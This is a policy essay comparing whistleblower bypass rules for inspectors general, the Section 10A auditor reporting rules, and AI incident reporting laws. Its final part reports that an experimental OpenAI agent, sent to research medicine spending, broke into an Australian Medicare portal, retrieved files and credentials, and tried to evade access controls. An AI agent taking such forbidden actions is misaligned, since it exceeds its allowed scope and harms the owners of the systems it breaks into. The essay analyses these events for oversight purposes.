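Klitenic's position came from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch authoritative legal advice. Its head, Steven Engel, signed the opinion, *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019).

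Engel took "intelligence activity" to mean work that the intelligence agencies carry out, such as gathering intelligence. The National Security Act of 1947 and a long-standing executive order use the phrase that way. The President is not part of the intelligence community as Congress defined it, and Engel regarded the call as diplomacy. He therefore concluded that the alleged misconduct did not relate to the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity.

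Engel also relied on the limits of an inspector general's job. Courts had held that inspectors general may examine how an agency carries out its mission but may not carry out the mission themselves. By that logic, Atkinson could review how the director dealt with foreign interference in elections, but he could not investigate the interference itself. Engel saw no reason why an urgent concern should cover more than the inspector general could investigate.

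He accepted that an outsider's conduct could sometimes qualify, for example if someone defrauded an intelligence agency or conspired with one of its employees. But none of the later steps applied to a complaint that was not an urgent concern, so the director had no duty to forward it.

Engel did not argue that the government should ignore the allegations. Another law requires agencies to report suspected crimes by government employees to the Attorney General, and the complaint had already gone to the Justice Department's Criminal Division. Engel mentioned constitutional concerns about giving diplomatic communications to Congress but did not base his conclusion on them.

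### The inspectors general object

Atkinson had reasoned that the director leads the agencies that protect elections from foreign interference. Trump had ordered the director to assess such interference after each federal election. Atkinson also noted that a senior official who sought foreign help in an election could face serious counterintelligence risks.

On October 22, inspectors general from across the government supported him in a letter from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. They argued that because the director had responsibilities for election interference, he must also be able to review its cause. They added that White House officials had allegedly stored the record of the call on a computer system reserved for highly sensitive intelligence, and that misusing that system could itself be an urgent concern.

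Their broader objection was that Congress had entrusted the decision to the inspector general. According to Euronews (2019), they wrote that the Justice Department had "substituted its judgment" for his and that its opinion would discourage whistleblowers.

They also worried about their own reports, because the urgent-concern procedure "mirrors" the seven-day provision, according to the council's letter. An agency head who disliked a seven-day letter might likewise ask a government lawyer to find that the problem was not "particularly serious or flagrant".

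Engel replied on October 25 in a letter from the Office of Legal Counsel (2019). He wrote that the director's interest in election interference did not turn every report about a foreign threat into an urgent concern. Atkinson had not analyzed the allegation about the computer system, and Maguire had testified that the matter was outside his authority. Engel also argued that the law left the inspector general to decide only whether a complaint was credible. Nobody had the final say on what counted as an urgent concern, so each official had to check whether the law applied before acting on it.

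Atkinson had also worried that an employee who used the procedure in good faith could lose legal protection if lawyers later decided the complaint was not an urgent concern. Engel answered that his opinion had not interpreted any of the rules against retaliation, and he listed other laws that protect people who go to an inspector general. But he did not say whether the protection in Atkinson's own statute would cover the complainant.

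Engel had the better argument about the definition of "urgent concern." A conversation between two presidents is hard to describe as the operation of an intelligence activity, and Atkinson's reading could have made almost any invitation to foreign interference an urgent concern, no matter who issued it.

Engel's view of the procedure is harder to defend. It let Maguire, who had to forward the complaint, rely on a ruling that he had no such duty, issued by a lawyer who, like Maguire, worked for the President. The Criminal Division was not an obvious substitute for Congress either, since the complaint said Trump wanted Ukrainian investigators to meet Attorney General William Barr, who led the Justice Department.

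Maguire could have forwarded the complaint with Engel's opinion attached as his comments, and the committees could have judged both. Coogle takes no position on whether the complaint was an urgent concern, but she argues that the department undermined the process by overriding the inspector general. An AI developer's auditors would face a similar problem if the company's lawyers could decide that a finding did not need to go to a regulator.

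In the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2022, Congress gave the inspectors general of the intelligence community and its agencies "sole authority" to decide what counts as an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). A director can no longer use Engel's argument to overrule them, but still has to forward the complaint.

### The bypass

Congress had already given Atkinson a way to report disagreements with the director directly to the intelligence committees. Under 50 U.S.C. 3033(k)(3), an inspector general who cannot resolve differences with the director that affect the office's duties must immediately notify the committees and send them a report. The inspector general must also do so when an investigation focuses on certain senior intelligence officials.

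Congress could add a similar clause to the ordinary seven-day provision. In an older version of the CIA inspector general's statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 403q*, a clause on unresolved differences with the director immediately follows a seven-day rule.

Atkinson used the bypass on September 17, 2019. He cited the clause and declared an impasse in his second letter to Schiff and Nunes (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). He said the dispute was preventing him from carrying out his responsibilities to the complainant and from keeping Congress informed. Maguire also seemed to have no intention of telling the complainant how to contact the committees securely. Atkinson suggested that the dispute might have exposed a "gap in the law".

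But he considered himself bound by the decision Maguire had reached with the Justice Department. He had asked Maguire for permission to tell the committees at least the general subject of the complaint and had not received it. He therefore used the bypass to tell the committees that he and Maguire disagreed, but did not tell them what the complaint was about.

The complaint became public eight days later. Engel afterward wrote that Atkinson's notice to Congress had started negotiations that "led directly" to Trump's decision to release the complaint and the record of the call. Engel had a reason to emphasize this because it made his opinion look less harmful. The Washington Post had also reported on September 18 that the complaint involved Trump's communications with a foreign leader, and Schiff was pressing Maguire to hand the complaint over. The notice probably helped, but nobody can say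 whether it would have been enough without the publicity.

Kevin McCarthy, Nunes and Jim Jordan, all senior House Republicans, attacked the complaint as a collection of press reports and speculation (McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019)). The complainant's lack of firsthand knowledge was a good reason for caution, but Atkinson only had to decide whether the allegations appeared credible. Congress could check the central allegation itself once the White House released the record of the call.

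The bypass did not protect Atkinson's job, and Trump removed him the following spring. Under the statute, only the President can remove the intelligence community's inspector general (Legal Information Institute, 2019).

Under the clause, the inspector general also decides when a disagreement cannot be resolved, whereas US securities law gives a company's auditor a fixed deadline for bypassing an unresponsive board.

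### The complaint about Gabbard

On May 21, 2025, an intelligence employee filed a complaint alleging that someone had restricted distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes. The employee also alleged that an intelligence agency's legal office had failed, for political reasons, to report a potential crime to the Justice Department. AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026) identifies the accused lawyer as Gabbard's general counsel.

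The report concerned a call the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted, in which two foreign nationals discussed a person close to Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. The complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said his client accused Gabbard of taking a paper copy to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Gabbard allegedly also told the NSA to send the classified details only to her instead of distributing a report more widely. An intelligence official said analysts could not tell whether the conversation was gossip or deliberate misinformation. Gabbard denied wrongdoing.

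Tamara Johnson, a career official, was the acting inspector general at the time. She first decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not determine whether they were credible. After receiving new evidence, she wrote on June 9 that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) describes both decisions. Johnson's office closed the case in June.

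Also on June 9, Senator Mark Warner and three other senior Democrats wrote to Gabbard, accusing her of interfering with the inspector general's independence (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Senior Congressional Intelligence & Defense Leaders Press DNI Gabbard Over Illegal Interference*, 2025). Their accusation is not evidence that she influenced Johnson's findings.

Democrats later said Gabbard should have sent Congress the complaint within 21 days. Gabbard called this a "blatant lie" and said the deadline applied only if the inspector general found a complaint both urgent and apparently credible, according to Martina in *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress*. Gabbard was right about the rule. Warner had some basis for saying Johnson had made a "ruling of urgency", since Johnson had found that the allegations would be urgent if true. But Johnson never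 found them credible, so Gabbard's seven-day period never began.

Some of Gabbard's defenders also overstated Johnson's findings. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee, said she had found the complaint not credible. That was true of the first allegation, but she had reached no conclusion about the second.

### Eight months for security instructions

The complainant still had the right to take the allegations to the committees and chose to do so, but had to wait for security instructions from Gabbard's office. The inspector general's office asked for those instructions at least once a month from June.

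Christopher Fox, a former aide to Gabbard, took over as inspector general in October. Her general counsel told him that the complaint's complex classification had contributed to the delay. In November Bakaj complained in a letter to Gabbard's office, which the two intelligence committees also received. Fox raised the matter with Gabbard in December. She said she had not known about it and promised to provide the instructions as soon as practicable. She later said that she learned of the request on December 4 and had taken "immediate action".

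Fox received her final approval on January 30, 2026, 57 days after December 4. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) cites his office as saying he hand-carried the complaint to Congress on the evening of February 2. That was 257 days after the employee filed it. Bertrand, however, reports that the leaders got access a day later.

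Several members of the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in Congress and the senior members of the intelligence committees) and some of their staff read the complaint and handed it back. Warner said it was too heavily redacted for him to judge whether it was credible.

The classification problem was probably real. Fox described the intelligence report as the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern complaint. Such material would normally reach the Gang of Eight only in an oral briefing. But the eventual solution was to take the papers to a few leaders to read, which does not seem complicated enough to need eight months.

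Fox also blamed the fall 2025 government shutdown and the wait for the Senate to confirm new officials in Gabbard's office. Not counting the shutdown, more than six months passed between Johnson's June memo and the day Fox went to Congress.

Gabbard may not have known about the request before December, although her office had been receiving reminders since June and Bakaj had written to it in November. As with Cuffari and the missing Secret Service messages, her staff may have known before she did, so the delay could last for months without Gabbard being clearly at fault.

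The complainant also needed instructions from an office the complaint accused. If AP is right about the second allegation, the complaint accused the general counsel's office too, which explained the delay to Fox. No public evidence shows that anyone there deliberately delayed the instructions, but neither the complainant nor Congress had a good way to check.

Neither Johnson nor Fox is publicly known to have used the bypass. Atkinson had set a precedent in 2019, when he declared an impasse and cited the lack of security instructions for the complainant. If Johnson had done the same after two unanswered requests, the committees could have learned of the complaint in the summer of 2025.

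It may not have seemed like an impasse, though, because nobody is known to have refused the request, whereas Elkins and Sheehan could point to officials who had said no. An inspector general who keeps hearing that lawyers are still working on classification has a weaker case for going to Congress, even if the delay does as much harm as a refusal. Fox may also have thought he could settle the matter with his former boss, and he did get her approval about two months after their meeting.

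In his letter to the committees, Fox wrote that he would probably not consider the same allegations an urgent concern. He noted that Johnson's office had closed the case in June without investigating further. The closure is weak evidence that the allegations were not an urgent concern, because an office might also close a serious case it could not assess.

Bakaj said he still had no instructions for approaching the full intelligence committees. He also said officials had raised concerns about executive privilege, which a President can invoke to withhold information from Congress. He offered to meet some members or their staff. In February, Gabbard's general counsel warned him that he or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material. The warning was legally sound, but it discouraged the complainant from using the only route to Congress that did not depend on a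 credibility finding.

Gabbard left office on June 18, 2026, according to *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI* (Bolt, 2026). Her successor would have to provide any instructions that Bakaj had not received by then.

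## A company auditor's one-day report to the securities regulator

Johnson and Fox had to judge for themselves when a delay had become an impasse. The outside auditor of a US public company has a simpler decision, because Congress set a deadline after which the auditor must bypass the board. Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, a company whose board receives a certain kind of report from the auditor has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the company doesn't, the auditor must send the report to the SEC within the next business day.

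Congress added the section in December 1995, in a law that otherwise made it harder for defrauded investors to sue companies and their accountants. The section applies to the accounting firm that a company hires to check its financial statements, not to the company's internal audit unit.

### From the auditor to the SEC

The procedure, in title 15 of the U.S. Code, starts when an audit turns up information indicating that an illegal act "has or may have occurred". An illegal act is any breach of a law, or of a rule with the force of law, so a bribe could qualify as well as a false invoice. The audit firm must determine whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it might affect the financial statements, including through fines and damages. Unless the act is clearly inconsequential, the firm must then tell management "as soon as practicable" and make sure that the audit committee,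 the group of directors who oversee the audit, is adequately informed.

Most cases should end there. The firm has to go further only if it concludes that all of these are true:

- The illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements, meaning roughly that it is large enough to matter to investors.
- Senior management has not taken timely and appropriate action to put it right, and the board has not made management do so.
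- The firm reasonably expects this failure to justify resigning or departing from its standard audit report.

The firm must report these conclusions directly to the full board, again as soon as practicable. The company then has one business day after the board receives the report to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor doesn't receive the copy in that time, it must send its report to the SEC by the end of the next business day, whether or not it resigns. If the board receives a report on a Monday, the SEC should hear by Wednesday.

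An auditor that resigns must still send its report to the SEC, but official summaries don't make this clear. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, prepared when the agency renewed its reporting rule in 2025, describes only a choice between resigning and sending the report. If resigning ended the duty to report, an auditor could leave without telling the SEC what it had found.

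Congress drafted these deadlines more carefully than the seven-day provision, because it stated when the company's day begins. The auditor can also easily check whether the bypass applies, since it depends on whether a copy of the notice has arrived. The auditor doesn't have to accuse the board of anything, whereas Atkinson had to declare that he and Maguire could not resolve their differences.

The SEC's rule, though, lets a company send a summary of the auditor's report instead of the report itself. Even if the summary is misleading, Section 10A does not require the auditor to send its report to the SEC, as long as the auditor received a copy of the summary.

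### Lawsuits and penalties

An auditor that accuses a client of breaking the law might expect the client to sue, so Section 10A protects the firm from liability in private lawsuits for any finding, conclusion or statement in a report it sends to the SEC under these rules. The protection covers only what the report says, so shareholders can still sue the firm for a careless audit, and the company can still hire a different auditor the following year.

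If the SEC finds that a firm willfully failed to send a required report, it can fine the firm and anyone else who caused the failure. It cannot use that power against a firm that never told the board, but it kept its other powers, including the power to suspend accountants from practicing before it.

The SEC brought its first cases against auditors under Section 10A on October 31, 2000. One was against Glenn Ohlhauser, the outside auditor of Solucorp Industries. The SEC alleged that Solucorp's managers had backdated a license agreement to cover up $500,000 in fees that the company had improperly counted as revenue, 40 percent of its total for the quarter. According to the complaint, Ohlhauser reasonably concluded during the audit that the agreement looked backdated, but did not take the steps that Section 10A required before he approved the accounts.

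In 2002 the court hearing the case ruled that an auditor's duties begin once the auditor knows of facts indicating that an illegal act *may* have occurred. FindLaw's *Greater Use of SEC Enforcement Tool Against Accounting Firms Has Important Consequences* explains the court's reasoning that Congress would not have told auditors to determine whether an illegal act was likely if the duty applied only to those who already knew of one. The SEC did not have to show that Ohlhauser was reckless or dishonest. He settled, and in January 2003 the court ordered him not to violate Section 10A again. Investment Executive's *Former auditor of Solucorp barred from appearing before SEC* (2003) reported that the SEC also barred him from appearing before it.

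The ruling gives auditors a clearer starting point than the word "aware" gives inspectors general, but it concerns only the duty to look into a possible illegal act. The report to the board and the one-day deadlines that follow from it still depend on the firm's own conclusions.

### About five reports a year

GAO counted the reports twice at the request of Representative John Dingell, and the SEC has since published an average.

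| Period | Reports | Reports per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to December 14, 1999 | 6 | 1.5 |
| December 15, 1999, to May 15, 2003 | 23 | 6.7 |
| First 29 years of the requirement | About 145 | About 5 |

The last total is the SEC's average multiplied by 29. It implies that companies and auditors have sent somewhat more than five reports a year since May 2003, so the rate seems to have changed little after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates audit firms, says in *Auditor Responsibilities for Detecting, Evaluating, and Making Communications About Illegal Acts* (2024) that the auditors' duties haven't changed in substance since 1995.

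Dingell called the count of 29 reports by 2003 "abysmal". In a letter published by the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats (2003), he asked, "Where are all the missing 10A reports?" and pointed out that the SEC had processed about 600 enforcement cases in its last fiscal year, about 23 percent of them involving accounting or auditing. That is roughly 138 cases in one year, compared with 23 reports in nearly three and a half years.

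Most of those cases probably did not require a report. Managers who falsify accounts usually hide it from the auditor, and some companies correct the problem once the auditor raises it. GAO's first count, *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A*, includes a narrower check that gives a smaller number. The SEC had identified seven further cases in which an auditor might have owed a report. It decided that four involved no illegal act requiring a report, and the other three were under active enforcement. If auditors had owed reports in all three, the total would have risen from six to nine. But the SEC could count only the cases it had noticed.

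The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main body, told GAO that companies usually dealt with illegal acts once their auditors reported them. The institute had not studied the question, and its members had an interest in that answer. But the SEC has reached a similar view. It attributes the small number of reports to the "high reporting threshold" and says the rule gives auditors leverage to make managers correct illegal acts. As with threats to send a seven-day letter, nobody has counted how many problems managers fixed because of this pressure.

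Companies and their auditors have used Section 10A far more often than inspectors general have used the seven-day letter, but thousands of companies are subject to the rule. If there were 5,000, five reports a year would mean one for every 1,000 company-years. That is a lower rate than for seven-day letters, since GAO's surveys found one in roughly 653 office-years. These rates don't prove that auditors are more reluctant to report, because a large federal department has more that can go wrong than a small company does. But they do make it hard to argue that the bypass made a rare report common.

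The published totals also don't separate companies' notices from reports that auditors sent after a board missed its deadline, so the bypass could account for most of the total or almost none of it. The bypass would still be useful even if auditors rarely used it, because a board has little to gain by staying silent if it knows the auditor will write to the SEC the next day.

### The missing $2.3 million

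A 2009 case shows how an auditor can discover something alarming without reaching the stage where the one-day deadlines apply. General Employment Enterprises, a small staffing company in Illinois, supposedly held $2.3 million in a certificate of deposit (a fixed-term bank deposit), which was about half of its assets and nearly all its cash. The SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015) describes what the company's auditor, BDO, did when it learned that the deposit might not exist. Five BDO partners settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

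| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 18, 2009 | The company's finance chief tells BDO that the bank has no record of the deposit |
| December 21 | BDO demands that the audit committee commission an independent investigation |
| December 23 | The chief executive resigns |
| Days later | BDO drops its demand |
| January 8, 2010 | The company files its annual report with BDO's clean opinion |
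| About March 2010 | BDO learns of a criminal complaint alleging that the deposit never existed |
| September 9, 2015 | The SEC sanctions the five partners |

By December the money had apparently come back, but from three entities unconnected with the bank. BDO had heard that the company's chairman owned one of them, and managers and directors gave conflicting explanations. In a five-page letter on December 21, BDO wrote that it did not have enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

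That letter did not start the one-day deadlines, because BDO had not told the board that a material illegal act had gone unremedied. If it had done so that Monday, the company would have had until Tuesday, December 22, to notify the SEC. If BDO had not received a copy of the notice, it would have had to send its own report by Wednesday, December 23, 16 days before the company filed its misleading accounts.

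BDO was sensible to start by asking for an investigation, because it needed to find out whether an illegal act was likely. But it should not have given up the investigation and approved the accounts without a rational explanation for the missing money. The company's managers share the blame. According to the SEC, two former chief executives each agreed to pay $150,000 to settle charges that they had misled BDO, also without admitting or denying the findings. SEC Actions' *The SEC, Gatekeepers and Saying Something* reports that BDO admitted the basic facts in a separate case in which the SEC accused the firm of violating Section 10A.

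Congress set strict deadlines for passing on a finished report but required the harder work before it only "as soon as practicable." Thirty-three days passed between the finance chief's warning and BDO's letter. The deadlines never start for an auditor that doesn't reach a conclusion, and reaching one may lose it the client.

Some auditors resign instead. In two months of 2011, more than 24 companies based mainly in China disclosed auditor resignations, accounting irregularities or both. Some of the auditors cited possible illegal acts under Section 10A in their resignation letters, but Francine (2012) could not establish whether they had also reported to the SEC. The rule on resignation covers a firm that has already reported to the board and received no copy of the board's notice to the SEC, so a firm that resigns while still deciding whether an act was illegal may have no report to send.

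### How an auditor differs from an inspector general

The company's audit committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, much as the heads of smaller agencies appoint their inspectors general. An accounting firm has other clients, so losing one should hurt it less than dismissal hurts an inspector general. Even so, BDO did not stand up to a company with less than $5 million in total assets.

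Section 10A also covers a much narrower range of problems. An inspector general can report waste, mismanagement or a safety failure that breaks no law. An auditor's report requires an illegal act with a material effect on the accounts. That requirement would exclude most of the inspector general cases described so far, and might exclude a dangerous AI model whose developer had broken no law.

The biggest difference is that the SEC can impose fines, while a congressional committee that receives a seven-day letter can question officials and embarrass them but cannot fine them. SEC officials told GAO that they investigated every report. Of the 29 companies named in reports by May 2003, the SEC had taken action against eight, was still investigating ten, and had closed the other 11 cases without formal action, in some cases because the company had gone out of business or fixed the problem, according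 to GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003).

The SEC can also punish auditors who fail to report, and by May 2003 it had brought seven such cases. Five ended in suspensions of one to ten years and one in monetary penalties, while the seventh was still in court. No comparable body can fine an inspector general who fails to send a required seven-day letter.

The SEC looked for missing reports by checking the notices that companies must file when they change auditors, which also disclose certain disagreements with the auditor. It received about 2,800 of these notices in fiscal year 2002, roughly half of them because the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. Congress has no similar signal of a serious dispute between an inspector general and an agency head.

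After those first cases, enforcement against auditors who failed to report seems to have faded. When Francine asked for any such cases brought between January 2007 and September 2011, the SEC searched its records and found none. It did sanction PricewaterhouseCoopers' Indian affiliates under Section 10A in April 2011 over their audits of Satyam, an Indian company, but for inadequate procedures to detect illegal acts. A 2018 SEC order against the auditor of Code Rebel, another company, relied on the same part of the section. These cases don't test the one-day rule, but they matter because an auditor that doesn't look for illegal acts may never find anything it has to report.

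The SEC treats the reports as confidential investigative records, which protects its inquiries and companies that may turn out to be innocent. It refused to tell Francine how many it had received each year from 2007 to 2011. GAO told her in June 2011 that it had not reviewed the subject since 2003. The SEC said that year that the computer system it had been developing in 2003 to track the reports was still not in use.

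## The 2026 Medicare portal breach and what AI developers must already report

Under Section 10A, a company's auditor can take bad news to a regulator even if the board would rather keep quiet. At AI developers, managers usually decide when outsiders hear about a serious incident. In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took about four weeks to tell the Australian government that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website. (An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.)

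### How the agent got in

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model was supposed to use published statistics, and it ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the company's statement.

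The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal where researchers look up statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs the portal. The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, and it did so, retrieving internal files and creating a small test file.

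In November a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of these dates from those documents, in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for tips from the public |
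| September 11 | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About September 19 | The Prime Minister's office hears of the breach |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| September 28 | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| October 6 | OpenAI tells a parliamentary inquiry that its response was "not good enough" |

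Many reports date the breach to June 18, because it was still the 18th in California when it happened. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* counts 84 days from then until OpenAI's email, which is a day too long because the count starts with a California date and ends with an Australian one.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records, and the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". He also said the agents' contact with three other government sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

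Both the company and the government were too reassuring at first. In its September 10 email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In the later statement relayed by IT-Online, the company said the model had retrieved some. It also said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, and had tried and failed to get around access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare. Trying to get around access controls is not normal use of a public website, even if the downloaded data was harmless.

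### Where the time went

The public heard about the breach 97 days after it happened. That time falls into three parts, each with a different remedy:

| Stage | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI knew | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring |
| From then until OpenAI's email | At least 29 days | A reporting deadline |
| From the email until the announcement | 14 days | A better choice of recipient |

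A reporting deadline would not have helped in the first 54 days, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed the breach. In July, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs after that attack.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the October inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during training, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let OpenAI alert the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. One quick alert is limited evidence, but it suggests that the first part of the delay was avoidable too.

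The 29-day delay is harder to excuse. Services Australia confirmed on September 15 that the vulnerability existed, so the portal had apparently stayed open to the same attack the whole time OpenAI knew about it. An attacker could have found the same way in. OpenAI did not need to know why its model had misbehaved before telling the portal's owner about the vulnerability.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. This suggests the company had been waiting for a fuller picture. Waiting can prevent false alarms, and OpenAI was sorting through a huge number of runs. But the email was still inaccurate after four weeks, and the company had to correct what it had said about credentials. An earlier notice that admitted it was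 incomplete would have served Services Australia better.

The company also chose a poor recipient for its email, an inbox that Services Australia's cybersecurity team checked once a day. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, and the team did not notice it for almost 36 hours. Kwon said his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts.

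The government was slow as well. The Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard nothing for nine days after the email. The emails show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, which suggests that some of the later delay was deliberate or at least convenient.

### Who at OpenAI knew

OpenAI's security team knew by August 12, but it is not publicly known when the company's leaders found out. Employees told Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in the New York Times report *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day decisions. The employees said the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved.

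Brockman and Stuckey are therefore the executives most likely to have heard in August, though this description of their jobs does not prove that they did. Altman knew by late September, when Albanese told him the delay was "way too long". It is not publicly known whether anyone told OpenAI's board before the email went out.

These gaps affect when a reporting deadline would start. If OpenAI had faced a deadline that started only when its full board received a report, as under Section 10A, its security team could have known about the Medicare breach for a month without triggering it. A deadline that starts when any responsible employee learns of an incident would be stricter, but a junior engineer might not recognize the incident's importance.

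Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Frenkel and colleagues, who saw the messages, the executives answered that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Better monitoring might have caught the Medicare breach in June, but the employees had taken their concern to the people responsible for the release schedule.

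### The urgent reports that laws require

Since January 1, 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required AI developers to report some incidents. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

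SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

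A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

The Medicare breach almost certainly fell below this threshold. Nobody was hurt, and the agent's access to a few files of health statistics did nowhere near a billion dollars in damage. Only the fourth category might have applied, but the agent got around the Australian government's controls, and there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to an emergency office in California, since SB 53 does not require a developer to warn the organization its model broke into.

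New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the bill that the legislature passed in 2025, the 72 hours began when a developer learned of facts that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, her office described the 72 hours as beginning when the developer determined that an incident had occurred. This difference could matter more than the number of hours, because a developer can take weeks to make that determination. Amendments in 2026 brought the New York law closer to California's, so a breach like Medicare's would probably fall outside it too.

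The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" (broadly the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

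The Act doesn't set a number of days for these reports. The deadlines come from a code of practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply, and OpenAI has signed it. Each deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What triggers the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
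| California's SB 53 | Developer to a suitable authority | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Provider to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | Signatory to the same bodies | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
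| EU code of practice | Signatory to the same bodies | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Signatory to the same bodies | Death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Signatory to the same bodies | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code is better suited to an incident like this because it treats serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category. It also addresses the worry about reporting before all the facts are in, by letting a company start with a short report and add details later. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident continues and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

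The EU rules probably did not apply to the Medicare breach either. They cover models on the European market, but OpenAI was using this one only internally, and the affected websites were in Australia. A breach that exposed only aggregate statistics also might not count as serious.

OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on September 10, after all of these deadlines would have passed. Counting from August 12, a 72-hour limit would have expired on August 15, the code's five days on August 17 and California's 15 days on August 27. The existing laws have short enough deadlines for this kind of incident, but their reporting thresholds are too high to cover it.

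### The routine reports

California also requires routine reports from large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing.

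This duty is valuable because the most capable models may exist inside a company for months before the public can use them. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and it can leave out an incident like the Medicare breach if it thinks the incident doesn't affect catastrophic risk. A developer that chose a six-month schedule would report about as often as an inspector general, but without the list of required contents that makes inspectors general's semiannual reports comparable with one another.

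Signatories of the EU code send the AI Office a report on each covered model's risks and safeguards. They must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the European market, with some exceptions. The company again writes the report, although in many cases the code calls for independent outside evaluators to help assess the model.

Illinois's SB 315 takes a different approach, with audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer had kept proper incident records and reported the incidents it should have. That would help detect missing reports, which the SEC has struggled to do among public companies. But a regular audit might not reveal until 2029 that a company had kept quiet about a breach in 2028, which is too late to protect websites left open to attack in the meantime.

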